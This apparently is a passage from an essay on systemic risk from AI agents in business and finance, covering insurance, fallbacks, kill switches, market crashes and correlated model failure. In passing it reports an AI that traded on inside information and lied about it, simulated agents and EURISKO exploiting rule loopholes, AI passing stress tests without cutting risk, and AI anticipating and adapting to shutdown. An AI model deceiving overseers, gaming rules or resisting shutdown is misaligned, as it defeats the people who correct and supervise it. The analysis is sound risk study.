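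Insurers have begun to exclude AI explicitly. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms that most American insurers adapt, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. Its definition of generative AI includes any trained system that can create text or code, so it would apply to an agent built on a language model.

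General liability policies mainly cover injury and damage, however, and a badly run AI business is more likely to cause financial losses. Companies insure against those losses partly through policies that cover professional mistakes and directors' decisions. The insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for such policies in 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

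It is hard to tell how many companies have lost cover, and many may not find out that they have until they make a claim. Joe Lam, who helped write the standard exclusions, told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) described a divided market in September, when most insurers' policies still did not mention AI. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that by November exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability policies.

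Erin Kenneally said in an interview for Hinton's *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (2026) that most companies had no AI-specific insurance policy. Her company sells risk evidence to insurers and so stands to gain from new AI policies. EconoFact found in May that most of the new policies covered only specific risks, many of which older policies may already have covered. Harbor, a start-up, has raised $10 million for a plan to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad decisions, and insure the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

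Insurers have good reasons for caution. They have little data on past losses, and a single fault can cause many claims at once. Lyons gives the example of a faulty AI inspection system that passes an entire defective production run, causing thousands of identical claims. If 1,000 insured firms each have a 1 per cent chance of a $1 million claim in a year, the insurer should expect to pay $10 million. If all those claims depend on one fault with a 1 per cent chance of occurring, the expected payment is the same, but the insurer must be able to pay $1 billion in a single year.

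The largest developers cannot buy enough insurance either. Carrier Management (2025) reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks. One source said the real figure was much lower, but all the sources agreed that it fell far short of the possible claims. OpenAI has considered setting aside investors' money instead. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. In the same filing, Anthropic disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses without limit, although a company can pay no more than it is worth. According to EconoTimes, it also warned that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a severe AI incident.

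*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that, for disasters with no history, one group write detailed scenarios and insurance underwriters separately estimate each scenario's probability and cost. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In 2024 a government programme asked them to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. A written scenario gives insurers something to price, but the price is still a matter of judgement, and they cannot price disasters that nobody has imagined.

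Exclusions could make some companies more careful. A wealthy company that loses its cover has to pay for its agents' mistakes itself, so it has more reason to choose its agents carefully than it had under silent AI. A company with few assets can still pass most of the loss to its victims.

### Capital and bonds

Regulators could require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets before they use AI agents for risky work. Shavell objects that such a rule keeps out firms that should be let in. For example, a chemical plant could cause several million dollars of damage, but so rarely that the expected loss is only $100,000. If the rule requires $2 million in assets, it excludes an owner with less than that who would gladly pay $100,000 to cover the expected loss.

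Compulsory insurance would let this owner take part, but the insurer may be unable to observe how careful the owner is. The 1986 paper's example is how well a power company trains the operators of a nuclear plant. In such cases the premium cannot depend on care, and a fully insured owner has no financial reason to take any. Shavell's *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* comes to the same conclusion.

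Insurers should find it easier to observe the training and conduct of AI agents than of human staff. They can read an agent's records, or run a copy of it through a thousand invented cases before setting the premium. Compulsory insurance may therefore work better for AI agents, at least for mistakes common enough to appear in the tests. The insurer also has to check that the company doesn't change the agent's model or instructions afterwards.

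A bond is a simpler arrangement, in which the company deposits money that its victims can claim. The amount could depend on the agent's authority. If an agent can spend at most $10,000 a day and a person checks its accounts every five days, it can waste at most $50,000 before anyone notices, so a $50,000 bond would cover the loss. This works for an agent that buys coffee, but an agent that sells crash insurance can commit its owner to paying far more than it spends. Its bond would have to match the largest possible payout, which few companies could afford.

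### Correcting every copy

All these substitutes try to recreate the pressure of bankruptcy, which AI may need less than finance did. A developer that finds a fault in a model can correct it for every customer who uses the updated version. When a bank fails, other bankers each have to learn from its mistake, and some don't. Kerviel and Adoboli cost their banks billions long after Leeson had ruined Barings.

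Widespread use also makes some rare faults easier to find. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake on one day in 10,000 at any given firm. A single firm would wait about 27 years on average to see it. If 10,000 firms use the model, about one firm a day would see it, and the developer could learn of it within a week. Banks could not learn about Leeson this way, because they did not employ thousands of identical traders. Faster detection is probably the strongest reason to expect AI-run firms to carry less hidden tail risk than banks did.

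The calculation assumes that the mistakes happen at different times and that somebody recognises them. If the model makes its mistake only in a recession, the mistake will appear at all the firms at once, and the extra copies won't reveal it any sooner. Fraud that leaves no trace in a firm's accounts may stay hidden at all 10,000 firms.

A correction can also introduce a new fault, as when the coffee agents stopped their sham trades and began selling real coffee below cost. An update with such a side effect gives every customer the new fault along with the improvement. Some copies don't receive the correction, because a developer cannot change a model that a company has downloaded and runs on its own computers.

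A developer also has to know what is wrong with an AI system before correcting it, whereas a bankruptcy court can close a firm simply because it hasn't paid its bills, without understanding its strategy.

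## Whether failed AI services could be rescued as banks are

Closing a failed firm is a poor remedy if thousands of other firms need its services the next morning. Governments have long faced this problem with banks, and they usually rely on a lender of last resort, a public body that lends during a panic when private lenders will not. Such a rescue can take a single weekend because the bank needs money. A company whose AI agents stop working may need something that takes much longer to provide than money.

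### Lending in a panic

Walter Bagehot, the editor of *The Economist*, set out the classic rule in 1873. In a panic, a central bank should lend freely to any sound bank that offers good collateral, and charge a high interest rate so that banks borrow only if they must.

The rule relies on the difference between a bank that is short of cash and one that is short of assets. Suppose a bank has $10 million in cash, loans worth $100 million and deposits of $100 million. It is sound because it owns $10 million more than it owes. If depositors suddenly ask for $40 million, it has to find another $30 million. In a panic, buyers might pay only 60 cents on the dollar for its loans, so it would have to sell $50 million of them and take a $20 million loss, which would make it insolvent. If the central bank lends it the $30 million instead, it can repay the loan as its own borrowers repay, and the panic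 costs it only the interest.

Now suppose the loans are worth only $80 million. The bank owes $10 million more than it owns, and borrowing cannot change that. The central bank's $30 million would let the first depositors withdraw all their money. The central bank would then recover its loan from the collateral, and the remaining depositors would bear the whole loss. This bank needs new capital, or it should close.

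A central bank creates the money it lends by adding a number to the borrower's account. If it creates too much, it may cause inflation, but it can't run out of its own currency.

The Federal Reserve lent on a huge scale in 2008. On 16 September it offered up to $85 billion to AIG, an insurer that had sold protection against losses on mortgage securities and could not meet the resulting demands for collateral. Between early September and the end of the year, the Federal Reserve's total assets grew from about $0.9 trillion to $2.2 trillion. Loans could not help banks that were short of assets, so Congress authorised $700 billion, and the Treasury used about $205 billion of it to buy shares in banks.

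In March 2023, two days after Silicon Valley Bank failed in a run by depositors, the Federal Reserve announced a new lending programme. By 15 March, banks had borrowed about $153 billion through its ordinary lending window, more than at the peak in 2008, and $12 billion through the new programme. The new programme accepted government-backed bonds at face value, so a bank could borrow $100 against a bond that would sell for $80. This was more generous than Bagehot's rule, because the collateral's market price did not fully cover the loan.

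### The cost of expecting a rescue

The main objection to such rescues is *moral hazard*, the tendency of people to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss. Suppose an extra cash reserve costs a bank c a year. Without it, the bank faces a run with probability p each year, and a run costs its owners L unless the central bank steps in. If the owners expect a rescue with probability r, the reserve is worth its cost to them only when

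c < p(1 − r)L.

If the reserve costs $3 million a year and there is a 2 per cent chance each year of a run that would lose the owners $200 million without it, owners who expect no rescue would pay for the reserve, because it saves them an average of $4 million a year. If they think a rescue is as likely as not, the reserve saves them only $2 million a year on average, and they will do without it.

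Brunnermeier argues that nobody would believe a government that promised never to rescue anyone. Officials have to decide so quickly, and with so little information, that they can hardly tell a bank that is short of cash from one whose assets don't cover its debts. They intervened in both 2008 and 2023.

Central banks have tried to limit moral hazard by staying vague about when they would lend, a policy known as constructive ambiguity. Brunnermeier expects it to fail against AI agents, which could infer the hidden rule from past decisions. Agents might also arrange a firm's affairs so that the central bank has to lend even though the firm is insolvent, and officials might realise this only afterwards. Brunnermeier proposes instead making the decision partly random, within announced limits. This would make it harder for a firm to raise r by studying the central bank. But a finance minister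 seems unlikely to let a large bank fail because of a random draw.

AI companies have already prompted similar worries. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee in June, West (2026) warned that investment in AI infrastructure was becoming riskier and relied increasingly on complex, opaque financial instruments. West urged Congress to stop an industry bailout that was "arguably already underway".

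### Where money helps and where it doesn't

Public money could rescue an AI developer that had only run out of cash. Anthropic, for example, has warned investors about its very large computing commitments. If a developer could not pay for its computers, a government loan could keep them running, and the company would still have its staff and models. Officials would have to judge whether the company was only short of cash or lacked the assets to cover its debts, as they do with a bank.

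Money helps much less when the model itself has failed. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put the cost at around $500 million. Delta could have borrowed that sum quickly, but it needed technicians and a working system for matching crews to flights.

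A country may also depend on a supplier it does not control. In 2008 many foreign banks were short of dollars, which their own central banks could not create, so the Federal Reserve supplied those central banks with about $580 billion. A government whose companies rent an American model is in a similar position, and Brunnermeier worries about firms relying on foreign technology that their own authorities cannot back up. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, is a partial remedy because no foreign company can switch off a downloaded copy.

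### What could take over

Several substitutes could do part of a failed AI agent's work. The times and costs in the table are rough judgements and vary widely between businesses.

| Fallback | Time to take over | Cost of keeping it ready | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained staff | Hours if they still do some of the work; months or years if the company has to train new people | Wages and regular practice | They handle far fewer cases a day |
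| An older model | Minutes to hours if the company has tested it | Repeated testing, and computers to run it | It may have the same fault |
| A rival supplier's model | Minutes if already connected; days or weeks if not | A second contract, and tests after each update | The rival may lack computers for so many new customers |
| Manual procedures | Hours | Printed instructions, drills and spare equipment | They cover only essential tasks |
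| Stocks of goods | At once | Storage, spoilage and the money tied up | They run out |

Both speed and capacity matter. Suppose repairs take R days, the fallback takes T days to start, and it can then do a fraction f of the normal work. The amount of work lost, measured in normal days, is

T + (1 − f)(R − T).

Suppose a company's AI service fails for 20 days. If staff take over after two days and do a quarter of the work, the company ends up 15½ days behind. If an older model takes over after half a day and does nine-tenths of the work, the company ends up only about 2½ days behind. Inventory can cover the time before the replacement starts. A shop with three days' goods on its shelves loses few sales while its staff spend two days learning to place the orders.

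If an AI developer fails, its rivals may not have enough computers to serve all its customers. Suppose the developer handled 40 per cent of all AI work, and its rivals handled the other 60 per cent using four-fifths of their computers. At full capacity the rivals could handle 75 per cent, so they could take on only 15 of the missing 40 percentage points. A central bank has no such limit when it lends its own currency.

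Keeping people ready is probably the most expensive fallback, and a company may not find it worth the money. Suppose AI agents have replaced 100 clerks, and the company considers keeping ten of them at $60,000 each, or $600,000 a year. It expects one serious outage every ten years, in which the ten clerks would save the company $4 million and its customers another $4 million. On average, the clerks are worth $400,000 a year to the company and $800,000 a year to the company and its customers together. The company will dismiss them unless its customers or a regulator insist on keeping them. If it expects the government to pay for part of its losses, it has even less reason to keep them.

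Dismissing the clerks also creates a hidden tail risk. The company reports $600,000 more profit every year, and the cost doesn't appear in its accounts until the outage. An owner who judges by results will probably think the change made the company more efficient.

A fallback can also decay without anyone deciding to give it up. Brunnermeier gives the example of satellite navigation, which has made paper maps harder to buy and left people worse at finding their way without it. If 5 per cent of the people who know how to do a job leave each year and nobody replaces them, about half will have left after 14 years.

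### Cash in the Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025 the power failed across mainland Spain and Portugal. According to Brunnermeier, card payments stopped working and people could pay only with cash. A few card terminals with batteries may have kept working for a while. Cash machines also need electricity, so cash mainly helped people who already had some when the power failed.

Several central banks keep an emergency supply of cash for this reason. Brunnermeier points out that as people use less cash, the network of cash machines, depots and delivery vans shrinks, and nobody could rebuild it quickly during a cyberattack on digital payments. A single shop gains too little from the network to pay for its upkeep, so the public sector often has to.

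Electricity was back almost everywhere by the next morning. Engineers restarted the grid using hydroelectric plants that can start without outside power, and supplies from France and Morocco. These worked because they did not depend on the grid that had failed. A fallback for an AI service must also work without the service that failed, and it's easy to overlook a dependence. For example, a company may have good emergency instructions that its staff can find only by asking an AI agent.

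### A model withdrawn overnight

Companies briefly lost access to two AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an order, received on 12 June, that barred all foreign nationals from the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. It understood that the government was concerned about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration of the technique and thought the technique exposed only minor vulnerabilities that were already known.

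Stan (2026) reported in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the shutdown came three days after launch. By 2 July Fortune had run a headline saying that Fable was back, so customers were without it for about 20 days at most.

Few companies could have come to depend on a model that was three days old, and Anthropic's other models kept working, so most customers could return to the one they had used the week before. The case is a poor guide to what would happen after years of dependence, but it shows how little warning customters might get. It also complicates the comparison with banks, because the government, which people would expect to organise a rescue, caused this interruption.

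### Separate markets and off switches

Anthropic could turn off two models in an evening because hardly anything depended on them. Brunnermeier considers it partly an illusion that regulators could do the same to AI trading systems. Suppose an agent buys $100 million of shares and is about to sell $100 million of futures to protect against a fall. If a regulator switches it off between the two trades, a 5 per cent fall costs its owner $5 million. Many such losses at once would lead to margin calls and forced sales. Trading programs also supply most of the standing offers to buy and sell, so after a shutdown many owners would find no buyer.

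Brunnermeier therefore wants to keep the separate market without AI traders running in normal times, as a fallback. In an emergency, regulators could let essential trades cross into it, which would make a threat to switch off the AI traders more credible. The human market would also keep people in practice. Maintaining it would take resources even when nothing goes wrong, but it could prevent a single failure from stopping all trading.

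A small human market might still be overwhelmed. If it normally handled 5 per cent of all trading, and essential trades made up 20 per cent of the total, it would suddenly have four times its usual business. It might also shrink over time, because traders would prefer the larger market, where buyers are easier to find. Someone would have to pay to keep it in use, much as central banks pay to keep cash available.

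Off switches should work better for many ordinary AI agents. If the owner of a vending business turns off the agent that orders stock, the machines keep selling what they hold, and a person has a few days to take over. An agent that controls a chemical plant is more like the trader, since stopping it halfway through a process could be more dangerous than letting it finish. The plant's designers need to decide in advance how to stop the agent safely.

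### Testing the loss of a model

Bank regulators already run stress tests to check whether a bank would survive an imagined recession or market crash. Brunnermeier proposes adding a scenario in which a widely used AI model fails, is compromised or disappears without warning. Regulators would check whether banks and payment systems could switch to rival models, return to an earlier version and keep their critical functions running. Countries would have to coordinate the tests, because their banks use the same few models. Brunnermeier also wants early rules that make it cheap to change suppliers or versions.

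Much of this test could be done for real. A company can switch off an AI agent for a day and count how many orders its staff can process, whereas a bank cannot rehearse a run by asking its depositors to withdraw their money. The company could start with a few branches during a quiet week. Regular drills would also keep staff in practice, and they are one of the clearer ways AI-run activity could be safer than banking was.

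Drills in which one company at a time switches suppliers would not reveal a shortage of computers at rival suppliers, because a company that accounts for a thousandth of all AI work will find plenty of spare capacity on a normal day. To find out what would happen if everyone moved at once, regulators would have to ask the suppliers how much extra work they could take, and check the answers by moving many customers on the same day.

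### Staff knowledge as a cushion

A drill is useful only if the staff know the business well enough to run it. *AI is leverage. Most companies are short on equity* (McCarthy and Padmanabhan, 2026) compares using AI agents to borrowing. A firm that borrows can take on more risk than its own money would support, and a firm that uses AI agents can do more work than its own staff understand. Banks absorb losses with equity, and the paper's equivalent, "AI equity", is deep knowledge of the business and the judgement to use it.

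One example is a $290,000 report that Deloitte Australia delivered to the government in 2025. Deloitte had used generative AI, and the report cited papers that did not exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Everyone who approved the report missed these errors, and a researcher noticed them only after the government had published it. Deloitte later gave a partial refund.

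The comparison with banks suggests that companies could measure the share of their AI agents' decisions that their experts can check. If the agents make 10,000 decisions a day and five experts can each check 40, that share is 2 per cent. The experts fall behind if more than 2 per cent of the decisions need their attention, just as a bank with equity equal to 2 per cent of its assets becomes insolvent if it loses more than 2 per cent of those assets. An owner who gives the agents more work without adding experts lowers the share, even if the agents are no worse than before.

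Unlike equity, knowledge mainly prevents losses, by helping people catch mistakes early, and does little to pay for those that still occur. Equity can cover any kind of loss, while an expert on pricing may be no help when the warehouse system fails. Banks can sometimes raise equity in a few days by selling shares, as some did to the Treasury in 2008, but a company that has let its experts go may need years to train others.

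### Whether resilience is enough

When money alone cannot fix a failed AI service, a government can still hire engineers, pay for computers and compensate customers during the repairs. This is slower than lending to a bank, but it should work as long as someone can still do the repairs.

In the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that society should rely mainly on resilience, its capacity to deal with harm when it occurs. They think most of AI's risks are too difficult to identify before people use the technology, so they prefer preparations that limit the damage from many kinds of failure. Their examples include early-warning systems, backup components, and machines that return to a safe state when they malfunction. They also favour competition and openly available models,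 because if many services rely on one model, a flaw in it affects them all.

Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic partly because they expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years, until they had redesigned their factories around it. A slow change would give companies time to discover faults while people could still do the work. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that more and more jobs will consist of supervising AI, which would preserve some of the knowledge needed for a fallback.

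Companies may be moving faster than this. McCarthy and Padmanabhan cite a 2026 survey by Zapier, a company that sells automation software, in which 71 per cent of leaders at large firms said their organisations had AI agents in production, up from 40 per cent a year earlier. But a firm with one agent answering routine emails would count towards the 71 per cent, so the survey is weak evidence that firms now depend on AI.

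Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their approach has limits. For example, a company that controls almost every consumer device could do catastrophic damage before it went out of business. They also concede that spreading powerful models widely could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, though they doubt that planning for such a system is useful.

Christiano is more worried about whether repair would be possible. In *What failure looks like*, society eventually becomes so dependent on automation that it "could not recover from a correlated automation failure", in which many systems fail together. After the first few systems fail, others face conditions they were not trained for and fail too. Frightened people then make further mistakes. Christiano thinks people without working machines could withstand this only if society had already made a large, possibly very expensive effort to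 depend on them less.

In the essay, influence-seeking AI systems also stop behaving well at this point. That is open to doubt, because the systems with the most influence would lose the most in a collapse and might try to prevent one. But widespread failure could be hard to repair even if no AI system tried to cause it. Engineers who normally use AI to find faults in software would have to repair the AI without it, and might also lack working payments, deliveries and telephones.

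The disagreement is partly about how much would still work after the failure. Spain and Portugal restored power within a day because their power stations were intact and their neighbours still had electricity. The resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend could work well against an outage at one AI company, when rival models and experienced staff are available. It would be much less reliable if the rivals had failed too and the staff had left years before.

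Reducing dependence also becomes more expensive over time. A company that still has its clerks only has to keep some of them. Once they have left, it has to recruit and train new ones, possibly with nobody left who remembers the work. Governments that want a fallback for essential services such as payments, hospitals and food distribution would therefore do better to pay for it early, while older systems still run and people still know how to use them.

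## Speed, adaptation and many copies of one system

A fallback helps only if someone switches to it before the damage is done. Finance already has some experience of failures that happen faster than the people in charge can respond, since trading programs can ruin a firm within an hour. AI agents may also adapt to rules faster than bankers do. Thousands of firms can run copies of the same agent, which creates a risk of *common failure*, where many firms fail at once because they rely on the same model, data or assumption.

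### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a few lines of old code. The account below comes from the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. One of its functions, Power Peg, counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was full. This did no harm for seven years because nothing activated Power Peg.

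In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened, orders that reached the eighth server started Power Peg. It sent out millions of orders in response to 212 customer orders, resulting in 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold short $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others.

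Before the market opened, Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg. These could have warned staff of the problem, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop the trading. At the average rate, Knight's unwanted positions would have passed $2 million in less than a second. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which caused those servers to make the same mistake.

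The loss from a runaway system is roughly the rate of loss multiplied by the time until it stops. Knight lost about $10 million a minute. At that rate, an automatic check that stopped the router after one second would have limited the loss to about $170,000. No person could react that quickly, but the check only has to compare the shares going out with the shares customers ordered. The SEC listed this comparison among the controls Knight lacked.

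Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks mistakenly used test data to quote real prices. It fixed that system but did not consider whether others could send out wrong orders. A small failure like this is a useful warning only if people look for its general cause.

### The flash crash and the five-second pause

On 6 May 2010 American share prices fell by 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary of the report by the SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC.

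At 2:32 p.m. a mutual-fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took 20 minutes, whereas the company had taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts on an earlier occasion, when it used people as well as several programs.

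The program used trading volume as a proxy for willing buyers. Volume was a bad proxy that afternoon because high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were passing the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. If such trading doubled the volume from 50,000 to 100,000 contracts a minute, the program would raise its own sales from 4,500 to 9,000, even though no new investor wanted the contracts.

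The price of the futures fell by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped trading for five seconds. In Senate testimony for the exchange, Duffy (2010) said that a fall of 12.75 points, a little over 1 per cent, in about half a second had triggered the safeguard. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise, even though the fund company's program kept selling for several more minutes.

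A separate crisis then followed in individual shares. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved too far, so that staff could check whether the data were right. This was prudent for each firm, but when many withdrew together, some shares had almost no buyers left. The only remaining offers were placeholder quotes, which firms post to meet a duty to quote a price and do not expect anyone to accept. Some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier.

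The five-second pause across the whole futures market seems to have helped, although a single recovery cannot prove that the pause caused it. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reported that an official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after a big piece of news. Separate pauses by many firms, however, removed the buyers that the market needed. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported that regulators responded with a common rule, which required every American exchange to stop trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10 per cent within five minutes.

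High-frequency traders received much of the blame for the crash. *The Flash Crash*, a study based on the exchange's trading records, concluded that they did not cause it and had traded the same way on the previous three days. Their trading on those days would therefore have given no warning of the crash.

### Pausing other kinds of work

A trading halt works because most trades go through a few exchanges and can wait five minutes. Air traffic authorities can similarly hold flights on the ground, and power grids automatically disconnect some customers when supply falls too far short of demand. In each case one operator can reach everyone involved. No such operator exists for the AI agents that set prices in shops or order from suppliers. A developer that rents out a model comes closest, since it can turn off every copy it hosts, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026. But if every purchasing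 agent stopped at once, suppliers would all lose customers at the same time, much as shares lost their buyers in the flash crash.

The economist Jon Danielsson has become more doubtful about kill switches for AI. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Daníelsson, Macrae and Uthemann, 2019) said that any AI in charge of important financial regulation would need one. In December 2025, *AI and financial stability* (Danielsson, 2025) warned that AI cannot simply be turned off once other systems need it to function, and that AI might anticipate the shutdown and adapt to it.

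Many agents do not need to be halted as quickly as trading on an exchange. An agent built on a language model usually takes seconds to reach a decision, which is slower than trading programs were in 2010. In the vending simulation, goods took three days to arrive, so an owner who checked the orders every evening could have spotted a mistake before it had most of its effects. Speed is a greater danger in trading, payments and computer security, where actions take effect at once.

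### Searching for gaps in the rules

Regulators also have to worry about systems that work properly and learn to get around the rules. Daníelsson and colleagues argued in 2019 that financial rules are easy to exploit because the law requires them to be public, fair and reasonably stable. A bank supervisor generally can't keep its rules secret or change them at random, as a company can when defending its website from attackers.

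One example is EURISKO, a program that entered a naval war game in 1981 and beat every human player, partly by sinking its own slowest ships so that the rest of its fleet could outmanoeuvre its opponents. The organisers changed the rules for the following year, but EURISKO found new loopholes and won again.

The 2019 paper was mainly about what would happen if supervisors used AI. A bank that can get answers from an AI supervisor within seconds can learn what the supervisor will allow in far more detail than it could from a person. In the lecture slides of Danielsson (2026), *Artificial Intelligence*, supervisors are weak because they lag behind banks in using AI. Banks adopt it because rivals that use it earn more, while supervisors face no such pressure and still rely on written reports, inspections and conversations. Danielsson expects the most damaging behaviour to be legal, and gives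 the example of an AI that gets a portfolio through a stress test without reducing its risk.

Suppose a bank must show that it would survive a 30 per cent fall in share prices and a 20 per cent fall in house prices. An AI system could search for a portfolio that loses little in either case but loses heavily if interest rates fall. The bank would pass the test, report higher profits than a more cautious rival, and carry a hidden tail risk.

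The number of open gaps depends on how fast firms find them and how long supervisors take to close them. If firms find two a month and each takes 18 months to close, about 36 are open at any time. If AI raises the rate to twenty a month, about 360 are open, and supervisors would have to close each one within about eight weeks to get back to 36. This assumes there are always more gaps to find. Supervisors could also use AI to search a draft rule for gaps before they publish it. They hold data on every bank, which no bank has, so they might find gaps that a single firm would miss.

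The evidence for this worry is still indirect. Danielsson cites a controlled study in which an AI was told to maximise profits and obey securities law, but it traded on inside information and then lied about it. That AI broke a rule rather than finding a gap in one. The two coffee agents that got around the revaluation rule within a single run are a closer match, but they were only one pair in one simulation.

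### Old causes and faster crises

*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) argues that AI amplifies existing weaknesses in the financial system. Firms already borrow too much, run short of cash under stress, and hold positions that outsiders cannot see. AI makes the resulting crises faster and more severe because AI systems process information better, learn from the same data, act quickly, and have reason to do what others are doing.

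The last of these is easiest to see in a panic. Suppose a bank can sell a holding today and lose 2, or wait. If other banks sell, waiting costs it 10, and if they don't, waiting costs nothing. It should sell when

10q > 2,

where q is the chance that the others will sell. The bank therefore sells once it thinks the chance is above 20 per cent. Human treasurers reach different estimates at different times, so some sell while others hold or buy. AI systems that learned from the same data may all pass 20 per cent in the same second. But if they all put the chance at 10 per cent, none of them sells and the panic doesn't start. Danielsson accepts this, and describes an AI that decides to stay in the market as a stabilising force.

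Danielsson expects the worse result because banks aim for profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000 and for survival on the remaining one. An AI system has plenty of data about the 999 days, and people come to trust it because it does well on them. They then depend on it in a crisis, about which it has very little data.

The 2019 paper made the stronger claim that AI cannot reason about events it has not seen. The mathematical proofs of 2026 make that claim hard to defend in general. But they are weaker evidence that AI can reason about panics, because a proof doesn't depend on guessing what frightened people and competing machines will do next.

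Speed and similarity appear to be old problems in finance. Danielsson points out that the telegraph cable of 1866 cut the delay in news between the London and New York markets from about ten days to almost nothing. Automated selling contributed to the crash of October 1987, and in August 2007 funds with the same strategies sold at the same time. If AI only amplifies old weaknesses, old remedies such as less borrowing and larger cash reserves should still work, and regulators can apply them without understanding any model.

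Some responses would have to be faster. Danielsson estimates that AI agents react within seconds and banks start to withdraw money within minutes or hours, while official help takes days or weeks. *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability* (Danielsson, 2025) proposes emergency lending that starts automatically and official AI systems that communicate directly with the banks' systems. However, an automatic trigger is also a rule that banks' agents could exploit.

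The claim that AI brings no new causes is about finance. Outside finance, firms with no debt can fail together because they use the same model. Dependence on a common supplier is not new either. In 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed many of its customers' computers at once, and lower borrowing by those customers would not have prevented it.

### A thousand firms

The strategy with a 99 per cent chance of a gain and a 1 per cent chance of ruin in each period had a 55 per cent chance of going 60 periods without a loss. If 1,000 firms each have a 1 per cent chance of collapse in every period, their failures are independent, and each failed firm is replaced, about ten firms will fail each period and about 600 over 60 periods. The chance of no failures in a given period is less than one in 20,000. Regulators, insurers and competitors would soon know that something was wrong, and could study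 hundreds of failures.

If all 1,000 firms run the same model and fail only when it does, the average is still ten failures per period. But there is now a 55 per cent chance that no firm fails in 60 periods, and when the model does fail, all 1,000 firms fail at once. A regulator who saw 60 periods without a failure would probably think these firms much safer than the independent ones.

The result changes a great deal if firms use even a few different models. The table assumes that each model has the same number of customers and a 1 per cent chance of failing per period, and that models fail independently.

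| Models in use | Firms that fail with each model | Chance of 60 periods without a failure | Chance that all 1,000 fail in a given period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 55% | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 500 | 30% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.2% | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| 1,000 | 1 | Almost zero | Almost zero |

With ten models, a warning is nearly certain within 60 periods, at the loss of a tenth of the firms. Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies share some of their errors, so the real benefit would be smaller.

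Each firm's own risk is 1 per cent in every row of the table. A firm that considers only its own interests therefore gains nothing by choosing an unusual model, and may pay more for it or get worse service. The benefit of variety goes to customers and the economy, which gives regulators a reason to encourage variety.

Counting ordinary failures can also lead someone to underestimate the risk. Suppose half of each firm's risk comes from the shared model and half from its own mistakes. About five firms then fail in a normal period, and there is a 74 per cent chance that the shared model goes all 60 periods without failing. If it does, someone who counted the failures would have about 300 examples and would still put each firm's risk at half its true level.

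### What the models of 2026 assume

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, by the Federal Reserve researchers Nagaraj and Lee (2026), proves that a shared model puts a floor under the expected shortfall (the average loss in the worst cases) and that adding more firms cannot lower it. In the example above, about 1.9 per cent of 1,000 independent firms fail in the worst 1 per cent of periods. With a million independent firms, about 1.03 per cent fail. If the firms all share a model, all of them fail, whether there are 1,000 or a million.

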